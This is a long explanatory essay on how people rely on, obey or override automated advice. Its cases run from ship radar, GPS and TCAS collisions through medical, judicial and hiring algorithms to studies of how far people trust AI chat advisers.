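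Radar of that period showed where another ship was but not where it was heading. An officer had to work out the heading by plotting the ship's position several times, which nobody on the *Andrea Doria* did. The ships were also meeting almost head-on, when small errors matter most. At ten miles, misjudging a ship's direction by three degrees makes it seem half a mile to the side of its true position, which can be enough to put it on the wrong side of the bow. According to a later theory, the *Stockholm*'s officer also misread the range scale and thought the other ship was much farther away. The owners settled out of court, so no judge ruled on this.

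The *Andrea Doria* was doing almost 22 knots in thick fog, when her full speed was 23, and the *Stockholm* was doing about 18. Two ships closing at a combined 40 knots that sight each other at half a mile have 45 seconds before they meet. The rules already required a moderate speed in fog, and radar probably made 22 knots feel more moderate. But radar wasn't the only cause, because liners had raced through fog to keep their schedules before they had it.

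The international collision rules of 1972 require officers to consider the limitations of radar when choosing a safe speed, to plot other ships or track them by an equivalent method, and not to make assumptions from "scanty radar information".

### The *Royal Majesty*

The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston at noon on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people aboard. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) accident report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the cable to the ship's GPS antenna began to come loose within an hour, and by 1.12 p.m. the receiver had lost the satellites for good.

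The receiver switched to dead reckoning, using the ship's compass and speed log. It chirped faintly for about a second and displayed "DR" and "SOL" on a screen roughly three inches wide. It also marked the positions it sent to the autopilot as invalid. But the autopilot came from another company, whose designers had assumed that a GPS receiver without a satellite signal would send blanks, so it ignored the mark and steered by the dead-reckoning positions.

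These positions did not account for wind and current pushing the ship sideways. It drifted west-southwest at an average of only half a knot, but after 33 hours it was 17 miles off course. At 10.25 p.m. on 10 June it ran onto a shoal about ten miles east of Nantucket. Nobody was hurt. The damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

The officers had an alarm that should have sounded if the GPS position differed by more than 200 metres from the autopilot's own estimate. If v is the speed and direction given by the instruments, w is the drift and t is the time since the signal was lost, then

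GPS receiver's position = start + vt

autopilot's estimate = start + vt

true position = start + vt + wt

The first two stay equal however large the drift becomes. The alarm was comparing one calculation with a copy of itself.

| Check | Source of information | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly positions on the chart | GPS receiver | Ship appeared on course |
| Map on the radar screen | GPS receiver | Ship appeared on course |
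| Position alarm | Compass and speed log, used twice | Silent |
| Loran-C, a radio navigation receiver | Transmitters on land | Correct but not used |
| Depth alarm | Echo sounder | Set to zero, as in harbour |
| Buoys and lights | Officers and lookouts | Misidentified or disregarded |

The chief officer testified that he had compared the GPS and Loran-C positions at 5 p.m. and 6 p.m. and found them about a mile apart. That is hard to believe, because if the drift was steady, the ship was already about 14 miles off course. The NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking the two.

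Bad luck contributed too. Early that evening, the chief officer expected to pass the buoy at the entrance to the shipping lanes, and a target appeared on his radar at the right time and place. It was probably a different buoy, which marked a wreck about 15 miles away. Glare from the setting sun kept him from seeing it, and he didn't think he needed to, because the GPS showed the ship on course.

The second officer, who took over at 8 p.m., never saw the next buoy but told the captain that he had. He later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track". Sighting the buoy was supposed to be a check on the GPS, but he had relied on the GPS to report it. Lookouts reported red lights to the left, which came from radio towers on Nantucket, and later blue and white water ahead. He did nothing about either report. If he had set the depth alarm properly, it might have warned him 40 minutes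 before the grounding.

This was automation bias, but the company's rules had made it easy. They required officers to check the position at least every 30 minutes, and the captain wanted it plotted every hour. Neither rule required a second source, so an officer could comply by copying numbers from the GPS to the chart all night. The officers also had no formal training in the bridge system. The position alarm had usually gone off in earlier GPS failures, so they had reason to take its silence as a sign that the GPS was working. The GPS had also worked well for more than three years, and most people would have stopped doubting it long before then.

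### How TCAS works

At cruising height, two airliners flying towards each other can close several miles in half a minute. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is meant for the rare cases when air traffic control fails to keep them apart. It sends radio signals to nearby aircraft, whose transponders reply with their altitude. It works out the distance from the delay before the reply, and gets a rough bearing from a directional antenna.

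TCAS then estimates the time left before the aircraft meet:

time left = distance / closing speed

At high altitude, the Traffic Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) issues a traffic advisory about 48 seconds before the closest approach, so that the crew can look for the other aircraft. At about 35 seconds, if the two aircraft are still too close in height, it issues a resolution advisory, such as "climb, climb". If both aircraft have TCAS, the two units exchange messages so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend, which is part of what makes each order safe.

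### Überlingen

Late on 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev with 69 people aboard and a Boeing cargo aircraft with two pilots were both at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. The controller in Zurich was working alone while a colleague rested, a practice his company had tolerated for years. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigation bureau (BFU), gives the last 50 seconds from the flight recorders.

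| Seconds before collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" |
| 43 | Controller begins an order to descend | |
| 36 | TCAS: "climb, climb"; crew starts down | TCAS: "descend, descend" |
| 29 | Controller repeats the order | Crew is descending |
| 22 | | TCAS: "increase descent" |
| 13 | | Crew reports its TCAS descent to Zurich |
| 8 | TCAS: "increase climb" | |
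| 0 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people died. The Tupolev's copilot had pointed out that the instruction from the collision avoidance system (TCAS) was to climb, but the pilot in command answered that the controller was guiding them down.

The controller's order could have worked if the Boeing had stayed level, because the Tupolev descended about 1,100 feet before the collision and would have passed underneath. The two TCAS orders would also have worked if both crews had followed them. But the Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both planes descended and collided.

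A climb would have been safe for the Tupolev whether the Boeing descended or stayed level, but the Tupolev's crew could not be sure of that. The controller, whose job was to keep aircraft apart, had begun giving them an order seven seconds before the TCAS order began. He did not know what instructions TCAS had given either crew. He also told the Tupolev's crew that the other aircraft was to their right when it was to their left, which may have made them wonder whether there were two other aircraft.

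A similar accident had nearly happened over Japan in January 2001. One crew followed a controller's mistaken order to descend, despite a TCAS instruction to climb, while the other crew descended as TCAS instructed. A pilot saw the other plane and manoeuvred at the last second to avoid a collision, but about 100 people were injured.

### The rule after Überlingen

Before the collision, crews had no consistent rule for responding to an advisory. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that ambiguous international regulations had led national authorities and manufacturers to different procedures. The documents that the BFU quotes show these differences. German guidance let pilots disregard an advisory if they could see the other aircraft and judged that no manoeuvre was needed, but told them never to manoeuvre against it. Boeing's training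 manual said only that manoeuvring against an advisory was "not recommended".

The BFU argued that the only procedure TCAS allows after a resolution advisory is to follow it. FlightGlobal reports that this holds even if the crew has to depart from a controller's instructions. In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, made explicit that the advisory takes priority over the controller. According to OPSGROUP, an organisation for flight crews and operators, pilots must now follow the advisory unless a greater danger, such as terrain or a stall, makes that unsafe.

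This goes beyond the usual meaning of a decision aid. The pilot is still flying the aircraft and can reject the advice, but she is no longer allowed to reject it just because she disagrees.

Engineers also changed TCAS. The version Europe now requires is better at detecting when both aircraft are moving the same way and reversing one of the orders.

### How often pilots comply

Pilots often fail to follow the rule properly. Fortune (2015) reported on a study by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, in which about 25% of pilots did not take the correct evasive action. The figure was 36% for follow-up alarms.

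Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) provide the most detailed figures in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*. They used a year of radar data from the busiest European airspace to examine 1,176 initial advisories that lasted at least eight seconds. Their summary, *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA*, classified only 38% as followed and 58% as either flown in the opposite direction or not followed. *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, from the international federation of air traffic controllers (IFATCA), puts the share flown in the opposite direction at 34%.

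The 38% makes pilots look worse than they are. The standard for a good response allows five seconds to react and then a moderate acceleration. A level aircraft told to descend needs another 3.1 seconds to reach the required 1,500 feet a minute, so a pilot who follows the standard exactly will just miss the eight-second mark. After 12 seconds the results were much better, although pilots were still not flying almost a third of the advisories correctly.

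Slow reactions can't fully explain why pilots failed to follow orders to climb or descend. According to FlightGlobal, correct compliance never exceeded 30%, however long the advisory lasted. Even with a generous margin, about half of these pilots didn't reach the required rate, and up to 22% went the wrong way.

Pilots report higher compliance than the radar study found. In a survey of 3,800 pilots by EUROCONTROL and the airline association IATA, 15% of advisories were not followed, and 6% of responses were in the opposite direction. A pilot who climbs too gently may well remember complying, while the radar study would count a failure. Compliance rates also depend on the measure used. In *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*, Pritchett and Fleming (2013) found that pilots complied for 96.6% of an advisory's duration on average, but complied fully in only 68% of runs.

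The most common reason pilots gave for not following an advisory, in 45% of cases, was that they could see the other aircraft. The old German guidance allowed this exception. It is a poor reason at night, when a pilot sees only lights and may be looking at the wrong aircraft. Pritchett and Fleming found that their training programme helped. Airbus also offers a function that lets the autopilot, rather than the pilot, fly the advisory.

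Michalski and Drozdowski also found that aircraft passed farther apart vertically when crews followed the advisory correctly. But they did not study why pilots failed to comply, so their figures don't distinguish deliberate overrides from late or clumsy flying.

### When to check and when to obey

The *Royal Majesty*'s officers had a day and a half to compare two receivers. The comparison would have taken about a minute, a trivial inconvenience compared with running aground. If the receivers had disagreed, the ship could have slowed down while somebody found out why. The crews at Überlingen had only 36 seconds to act, which was too little time for that kind of investigation.

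Pilots also had to coordinate with each other. A ship's officer can stop to check a position without making anyone else's position wrong, but a pilot who replaces an order from TCAS, the collision-avoidance system, with her own judgement may make the other crew's order dangerous. If each of two crews independently obeys nine times in ten, both will obey in only 81% of encounters. This suggests that rules should require independent checks for slow decisions and obedience for fast ones that two parties must coordinate.

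The radar data raise some doubt about the second half. In 912 of the 1,084 encounters, or 84%, only one aircraft received a resolution advisory, so there was no second advisory to coordinate with it. But the pilot may not know which kind of encounter she is in. German guidance before Überlingen warned that TCAS might be coordinating with another aircraft "unknown to the pilot". Pilots therefore could not reliably follow a rule that required obedience only in the other 16%.

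A stronger counter-example is the alarm that warns pilots they are about to fly into the ground. A mountain doesn't move, so pilots don't have to coordinate with it, but airlines generally require them to pull up at once if the alarm sounds at night or in cloud. Obedience can therefore be mandatory even when no coordination is needed. The inequality for overriding advice explains the rule better. An unnecessary climb wastes some fuel and frightens the passengers, while ignoring a true warning kills everyone on board. If the crash is 10,000 times as bad as the unnecessary climb, the pilot should ignore the alarm only when she is more than 99.99% sure that it is false, and she can't become that sure in a few seconds.

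The need to act quickly is not enough reason to trust a warning either. In July 1992, a TWA airliner had just left the runway in New York when a false warning indicated that it was about to stall. The first officer believed that the aircraft would not fly and handed control to the captain, who put it back down with too little runway left. The aircraft burned out, though all 292 people on board escaped. The pilots had only seconds to decide, as the crews at Überlingen did, but here trusting the warning could have killed everyone.

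Nobody could have checked the sensor in those seconds, but TWA could have checked it earlier, because it had malfunctioned repeatedly on previous flights and mechanics had not traced the cause. An airline that expects its pilots to act on a warning without checking it must check the sensor before the aircraft leaves the gate.

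## How doctors, judges and managers treated computer advice

Aviation authorities can order pilots to follow TCAS, but doctors, judges and managers have usually been free to refuse a computer's advice. For decades most of them did so, even when the advice was more accurate than their own judgment. Breast clinics, by contrast, bought software that later turned out not to help.

### Formulas against experts

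In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of 3,000 people paroled from prisons in Illinois. For each person he counted how many of 21 facts, such as age and number of previous offences, favoured success on parole. Three prison psychiatrists also made predictions, and were slightly better than the count at predicting success but much worse at predicting failure. They left many cases undecided, while the count gave a prediction for everyone.

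In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl asked whether an expert's judgment or a fixed rule was the better way to combine facts already collected about a person. He reviewed about 20 studies that compared the two, and in every one the rule did at least as well as the experts.

The facts that a formula combines can themselves be impressions. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) describes a scale from 1941 that combined 30 ratings of patients with schizophrenia, some as vague as whether the patient had an "anal" or an "oral" character. Of the patients who went into remission after electroshock therapy, the scale had correctly predicted remission for 90%, while the hospital's psychiatrists had predicted it for 52%.

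Grove and Meehl also summarise a much larger review of 136 studies, on subjects from cancer recovery to bankruptcy. They counted a study as favouring the rule or the experts only if the gap was at least about as large as that between 50% and 60% correct. On that test, 64 studies favoured the rule, 64 were roughly level and eight favoured the experts. The eight had nothing obvious in common. The experts never had less information than the rule, and in most studies they had more. The full review, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* by Grove, Zald and colleagues, appeared in 2000 and put the rules' average advantage at about 10%.

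Part of the explanation is that people are inconsistent. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg fitted an equation to the judgements of each of 29 clinicians, who had used a personality test to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. Every equation predicted the patients' actual diagnoses better than the clinician it imitated, because it weighted the same facts consistently. *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* presents evidence that even a rule that weights every fact equally beats expert intuition at predicting a number from other numbers.

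Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, accepts Meehl's result but sets out three conditions it depends on: there are few possible outcomes, a machine can read the data, and the predictions are judged only on average. Predicting whether a prisoner will break parole meets these conditions, but diagnosing a patient whose symptoms nobody has recorded before does not.

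### A program for abdominal pain

In 1971 the surgeon Tim de Dombal and colleagues tested a diagnostic program on 304 patients who arrived at a Leeds hospital with sudden abdominal pain. A registrar, a mid-level doctor, examined each patient, and the researchers entered the findings into a computer. The treating doctors did not see the program's diagnosis. Surgery usually established the final diagnosis, so the researchers could check both the doctors' diagnoses and the program's against it.

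| | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|
| House surgeons (266 patients) | 72.2% |
| Registrars | 77.0% |
| Most senior doctor to see the patient | 79.6% |
| Computer | 91.8% |

The senior doctors often saw patients hours after the registrar had, when the signs had become clearer, so the comparison probably favours them. The computer recognised 84 of the 85 cases of appendicitis. It wrongly diagnosed appendicitis in six patients whose pain had no serious cause, compared with 27 for the senior doctors. About 20 patients had an operation that found nothing.

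The program used Bayes' rule to compare seven diagnoses, starting from how common each was among earlier patients. *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain*, a 1999 commentary by Hasman, explains why this made the program hard to use in other hospitals. Hospitals receive different mixtures of patients, depending on whom family doctors send. In Leeds, 28% of the patients had appendicitis. If a set of symptoms is three times as common in patients with appendicitis as in the others, a Leeds patient with those symptoms has a 54% chance of appendicitis. In a hospital where only 15% of patients have appendicitis, the chance is 35%, and a program that still assumed the Leeds figure would recommend too many operations. Doctors elsewhere also used some medical terms differently, and Hasman thinks this could make the program dangerous until those doctors were retrained.

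A later British trial of computer-aided diagnosis, covering 16,737 patients, had better results. Doctors' initial diagnoses went from 46% correct to 65%, and needless operations fell by almost half. Some of the gain may have come from the structured form that the program required doctors to fill in, rather than from the computer's advice. Hasman reports that the form alone seemed to make doctors more accurate. In a separate evaluation, doctors' own accuracy rose from 73% to 84% during five months of feedback from the computer, then dropped back when the feedback stopped.

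Despite these results, few hospitals used the program regularly. Hasman blames the time it took. The desktop version needed five minutes per patient, or 75 to 100 minutes a day for a doctor who saw 15 to 20.

At five minutes each, the 304 patients in the Leeds trial would have taken about 25 hours. The computer was right about 37 more of them than the senior doctors were (279 against 242), so a hospital that always followed it would have spent about 41 minutes for each extra correct diagnosis, which is less time than an unnecessary operation takes. But the doctor spends that time while the patient gets most of the benefit, and the doctor may not believe there is any. In a Dutch study that Hasman describes, junior emergency doctors were more than 90% confident of their diagnoses, but fewer than 60% of the diagnoses were correct. A doctor who thinks she is right nine times in ten expects a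 program to prevent at most ten errors per 100 patients, when she may be making 40.

### MYCIN

In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford University developed MYCIN, a program that recommended antibiotics for serious infections. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) tested it on ten difficult cases of meningitis. Each case had ten prescriptions: MYCIN's, the treatment the patient had received, and those of seven Stanford doctors and a medical student. Eight specialists from other institutions rated all 100 without knowing that a computer had written some of them.

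The specialists found 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, compared with an average of 55.5% for the five members of Stanford's infectious disease faculty and 30% for the student. MYCIN led the best faculty member by only two ratings out of 80, so it is safer to say that the program equalled the experts than that it beat them. The scores also show how little the experts agreed. If nearly half of the country's specialists would reject a doctor's treatment, that doctor can't easily tell whether a computer's different answer is better.

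According to *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, hospitals never used MYCIN in routine care, even though it could explain its reasoning, correct spelling mistakes and accept the first few letters of an answer. Doctors never had the chance to refuse its advice on the wards, though people often cite it as advice that doctors refused. Yu and colleagues had left open whether doctors would accept it, what it would cost and who would be legally responsible. In 1984, *Anticipating the Second Decade* still listed fitting such programs into a doctor's daily routine as an unsolved problem.

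### What doctors had against the advice

Common explanations for doctors' reluctance to use computer advice are disruption to their workflow, liability, professional standing and doubt that a formula fits the individual patient. The workflow explanation has the best evidence, because the time doctors spend using the advice can be measured.

The fear that a doctor who follows a computer and harms a patient will have no defence looks exaggerated, at least for ordinary treatments. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked about 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor who had accepted or rejected an AI's advice and harmed a patient. If the AI had recommended the standard treatment, participants thought a doctor who accepted its advice more reasonable than one who rejected it. If the AI had recommended something unusual, rejecting the advice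 gave the doctor no comparable advantage. But participants read only a short description of the case, while a jury would hear lawyers argue it at length.

Grove and Meehl think poor scientific training is probably the biggest reason practitioners resist formulas, since many did not know that anyone had made the comparisons. They also suspect pride and fear of losing one's job, and imagine telling 20 social workers who write reports for judges that two of them and a formula could do the work. They present no measurements of these motives, and it is easy to attribute bad motives to people who disagree with you. Arkes, Shaffer and Medow (2007) offer better evidence. In *Patients Derogate Physicians Who Use a Computer-Assisted Diagnostic Aid*, they found that people thought a doctor less able if she had consulted a computer. A doctor who wants her patients' respect therefore has a reason not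 to use the program, even if she trusts it.

Patients also doubt that a computer will notice what is special about them. In *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019) offered students a free stress assessment. Of those who expected a doctor to do it, 40% signed up, compared with 26% of those who expected a computer. The reluctance was greatest among people who considered themselves unusual. Many patients have since begun asking language models medical questions, so this reluctance may have partly worn off.

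Grove and Meehl reject the objection that statistics about other people don't apply to a unique individual. They argue that if a surgeon proposed an operation, you would want to know how many people die of it, and you would not be satisfied to hear that you are unique. You may differ from every earlier patient, but their results are still the best guide to yours unless someone can say which difference matters.

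### Mammography software that spread without helping

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks suspicious spots on a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, after the radiologist has looked at it. American regulators approved CAD in 1998. Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, raised its payment for CAD in 2002, and by 2008 clinics were using the software for 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms.

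*Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography* (Fenton et al., 2007) covered 43 centres, seven of which introduced computer-aided detection (CAD). At those seven, the share of healthy women whom radiologists correctly cleared fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, and biopsies rose by about a fifth. The share of cancers detected rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, though this rise could have been due to chance. If it was real, and five in every 1,000 women had cancer, CAD would have caused about 30 more false alarms for every 1,000 women screened and found one more cancer for every 5,500.

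Lehman and colleagues (2015) examined whether CAD helped more once radiologists had gained experience with it and digital images were replacing film. Their study, *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, covered more than 600,000 digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009. Radiologists detected 85.3% of cancers with CAD and 87.3% without it, and their false-alarm rates hardly differed. The 107 radiologists who worked both ways missed more cancers when they used CAD. They may have assumed that an unmarked image showed no cancer, which would be automation bias. But CAD was not assigned at random, so differences between clinics or patients could also explain the result.

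The insurance payment probably explains much of the contrast with de Dombal's program. A clinic that used CAD received extra money for each patient whether or not it found more cancers, while a hospital that used de Dombal's program had to spare five minutes of a doctor's time. Promising early studies also encouraged clinics to use CAD, and perhaps so did the fear of being sued over a missed cancer.

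The latest AI software for mammograms has done much better. In MASAI, a randomised trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden, two radiologists read every mammogram in the control group, as is standard there. In the other group, software scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read those with lower scores, and two read those with the highest. This reduced the number of readings by 44%, and the radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the control group.

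Detecting more cancers isn't necessarily better, because some of the extra ones might never have harmed anyone. For the final results, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, the investigators therefore counted interval cancers, which appear between screenings. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial was designed only to show that AI-supported screening was no worse, and it did. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and did not increase false alarms.

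The MASAI results do not contradict the 2007 and 2015 evaluations. The software is better now, and MASAI also used it differently, to decide which images a second radiologist should read. The trial did not test whether radiologists who use the software become worse at reading images without it, as may have happened to endoscopists in Poland.

### When the expert overrules the formula

Meehl himself gave the best-known argument for overriding a formula. In his example, an equation gives Professor X an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday, but you then learn that he broke his leg on Tuesday and is in a hip cast. It would be absurd to stick to the 84%. Hip casts are too rare for any researcher to have included them in the equation.

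Experts often think they have spotted a "broken leg", a fact that justifies overruling the formula, but Grove and Meehl show that most of these can't be real. Suppose a formula gets 600 of 1,000 yes-or-no predictions right, a doctor gets 500 right, and they disagree on 300. They score the same where they agree, so the whole gap of 100 must come from the disagreements. Exactly one of them is right in each disagreement, so the formula is right in 200 and the doctor in only 100.

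A few of her exceptions could still improve the results. Suppose 30 of the 300 involved something as plain as a hip cast, and she was right in 27 of them. If she had overruled the formula only in those 30 cases, the final decisions would have been right 624 times, more than she or the formula achieved alone. Grove and Meehl therefore advise experts to override the formula rarely, and only for very clear reasons. In 1996 they knew of no study that had tested this advice.

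In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied 15 companies that introduced an online test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated each applicant green (best), yellow or red (worst), but managers could still hire whom they liked. After companies introduced the test, new workers stayed in the job about 15% longer. Managers who more often chose yellow applicants over available green ones hired workers who left sooner, even when compared with managers who had similar applicants to choose from.

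Nobody knows how long the rejected green applicants would have stayed, but some were hired later, and these tended to stay longer than the yellow applicants whom managers had preferred. Managers might also accept a shorter stay in exchange for better work, but the researchers found no sign of this where companies had recorded output.

Judges varied more in how well they overrode computer advice. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who saw an algorithm's recommendation before deciding whether to release defendants before trial. Because cases reached judges more or less at random, the researchers could estimate how well each judge's overrides worked. When overriding the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than it did, and most did no better than if they had picked cases at random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm.

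The court would do best to let only the tenth of judges who improve on the algorithm's decisions overrule it, but it would first have to find them. Judges can't easily tell whether they are in that group, because a judge who detains someone never learns whether that person would have come back for trial.

Each of these comparisons depends on the outcome the score predicts. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac studied Virginia, where judges received a risk score meant to identify people convicted of non-violent crimes who could safely avoid prison. Judges responded to the scores, but the researchers detected no fall in imprisonment or reoffending. Young people often got high scores because they reoffend more, but judges were often lenient with them anyway.

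That leniency is an error when measured by reoffending. But many judges would say that a 19-year-old is less to blame than a 40-year-old for the same theft, and the score does not measure blame. I find this a much better defence of overrides than claiming superior insight. It does not help the managers in Hoffman, Kahn and Li's study unless they can name the other goal they were pursuing. It is also easy to abuse, because a judge can describe almost any prejudice as a goal that the formula left out.

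### Adding a person to a better machine

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured how well people and AI performed alone and together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The shortfall was about 0.23 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.39.

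Whether people and an AI did better together than either did alone depended on which was better to start with. In one experiment, people spotted fake hotel reviews 55% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they managed 69%. In another, on identifying birds, people scored 81% and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. People who know more than the AI seem to be better at judging when to listen to it. The losses were mostly in tasks that involved a decision. Tasks that involved making something, such as a piece of text, showed signs of a gain, but few experiments tested these.

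AI systems have improved greatly since June 2023, so the ones in these experiments are out of date. If the pattern holds, more decisions now resemble the hotel-review task than the bird task. MASAI suggests that one solution is to give the person and the software different jobs rather than have both judge every case. Comparing the pair with whichever does better alone is also a strict test, because a hospital often doesn't know in advance whether its doctors or its software will do better on its own patients.

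Chess gives some idea of how a person's contribution changes as the machine improves. Garry Kasparov, the world champion, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997, and the next year he helped start a form of chess in which each player consults a computer. In 2005 two American amateurs using ordinary computers won an online tournament of this kind against teams that included grandmasters. For years people cited the result as proof that a person with a machine would beat a machine alone.

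Suppose that a player corrects a share d of the engine's bad moves and spoils a share f of its good ones. If the engine errs on a share e of moves, the player improves the result when

e × d > (1 − e) × f

A player might correct 20% of an engine's bad moves and spoil 0.5% of its good ones. If the engine makes 50 bad moves in 1,000, she corrects ten and spoils about five good ones. If it makes only five bad moves, she corrects one and still spoils about five good ones, although she plays no worse than before. She stops being useful once the engine makes fewer than about 24 bad moves in 1,000.

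Engines have passed that point for most players. In correspondence chess, where the rules let players use engines and think for days, almost every game in recent world championship finals has ended in a draw, so even the specialists can rarely add enough to win. Chess is an extreme case, because the engine has all the facts and the goal is not in dispute. A doctor may still have information that a program lacks, such as that the patient has a broken leg.

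### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Two well-known sets of experiments seem to contradict each other about how ordinary people treat such advice. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to make predictions, such as how well business students would do, based on their applications. Participants then chose whether their pay would depend on their own forecasts or on a statistical model's. Those who had first watched the model make forecasts and learned the results were much less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform them.

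Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, had people make an estimate, such as a man's weight from a photograph, then see advice, then revise. Everyone saw the same number, but some believed that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. The researchers measured

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who guesses 150 pounds, is then advised that the answer is 170, and settles on 160 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. The average weight was 0.45 for advice from the "algorithm" and 0.30 for advice from the "people".

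Differences in the studies' designs explain most of the disagreement. Logg and colleagues' participants never found out whether the advice was right. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants turned against the model after seeing it make mistakes, but those who had not seen its results mostly chose it, which agrees with Logg's findings. Dzindolet and colleagues' students also turned against the computer's advice after seeing it make mistakes in the study with the camouflaged soldiers.

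Logg and colleagues also compared the algorithm with other people, whereas Dietvorst and colleagues made participants choose between an algorithm and their own judgment. When Logg and colleagues offered that choice in another experiment, the preference for the algorithm shrank. They also tested national security professionals, who gave the algorithm less weight than laypeople did and made less accurate forecasts as a result. So people can prefer an algorithm's judgment to a stranger's and still prefer their own to the algorithm's, and experts seem especially likely to favor their own.

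Participants in the 2015 experiments also had to accept every forecast or none. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey let some participants adjust a model's forecasts of students' test scores. About a third of participants chose the model when they could not change its forecasts, and about three-quarters chose it when they could move each one by up to ten points. In a second experiment, about as many people chose the model when the limit was two points as when it was ten.

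Adjusting a good forecast usually makes it a little worse, but letting people adjust a model's forecasts can still reduce the average error if it leads more people to use the model. Suppose people miss by an average of 24 points when they forecast alone, the model misses by 18, and adjusted forecasts miss by 19. If a third of people use a model they can't adjust and the rest forecast alone, the average error is 22 points. If three-quarters use the adjustable model, it is about 20.

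A tight limit on how far experts can adjust a forecast makes it less accurate in the rare case where the expert knows better. An expert who could change a forecast by only ten points would have to give Professor X a 74% chance of going to the cinema, even though he is in a hip cast.

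## Whether people rely on AI advisers in the same way

A navigation app shows an arrow and recalculates if the driver ignores it, while conversational AI advisers such as ChatGPT and Claude give advice in full sentences, offer reasons and reply to objections. They run on large language models (LLMs), which are programs trained on vast amounts of text to produce more of it. People can ask them about almost anything, so no single figure can describe how reliable they are. Someone who gets good help with a spreadsheet has learned little about how well the same program will advise her about a rash.

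### What people ask

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, cite figures from 2025 that put ChatGPT's users at more than 700 million a week. Most of their messages asked for information or practical guidance, and 30% concerned paid work. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, cite surveys in which one in six American adults consulted a chatbot about health at least once a month. The mixture differs between products. On Claude, which the company Anthropic runs, about 40% of conversations in one week of December 2025 concerned software development, according to Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*

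Like Waze's count of 65 million monthly users, these figures measure how many people ask for advice, not how many follow it. Someone who asks for three dinner ideas and then cooks something else still counts as a user.

### Learning whether an adviser is any good

Jones and colleagues tested whether people can tell a good AI adviser from a bad one over several conversations. Each participant first answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence in each answer. One question was whether the Earth, shrunk to the size of a billiard ball, would be smoother than the ball.

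The participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answer afterwards. The researchers told the adviser which answer to argue for. On the first four questions, that answer was correct every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. On the fifth, the adviser disagreed with the participant, and the researchers counted how many people switched to the adviser's answer.

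| Switched to the adviser's answer on the fifth question | Always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: unsure, with feedback | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Experiment 2: unsure, no feedback | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Experiment 3: sure and correct, with feedback | 67% | – | 21% |
| Experiment 3: sure and correct, no feedback | 38% | – | 48% |
| Experiment 4: sure, with feedback, AI adviser | 90% | 55% | – |
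| Experiment 4: sure, with feedback, human adviser | 51% | 45% | – |

When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed a reliable AI adviser much more than an unreliable one. Without that feedback, 48% followed an adviser that had always been wrong and 38% followed one that had always been right, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The 67% is easy to mistake for a success. In the third experiment, the adviser's last answer was always wrong, so everyone who switched gave up a correct answer. In hindsight that is over-reliance, yet it was a sensible bet. Across the experiments, 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. Suppose that a participant is therefore right 55% of the time when she feels sure, and that after four correct answers out of four she puts the adviser's reliability at 83%. If their errors are independent,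 the adviser is right in

(0.83 × 0.45) / (0.83 × 0.45 + 0.17 × 0.55) ≈ 80%

of their disagreements. The participants lost because the researchers had deliberately picked an exception.

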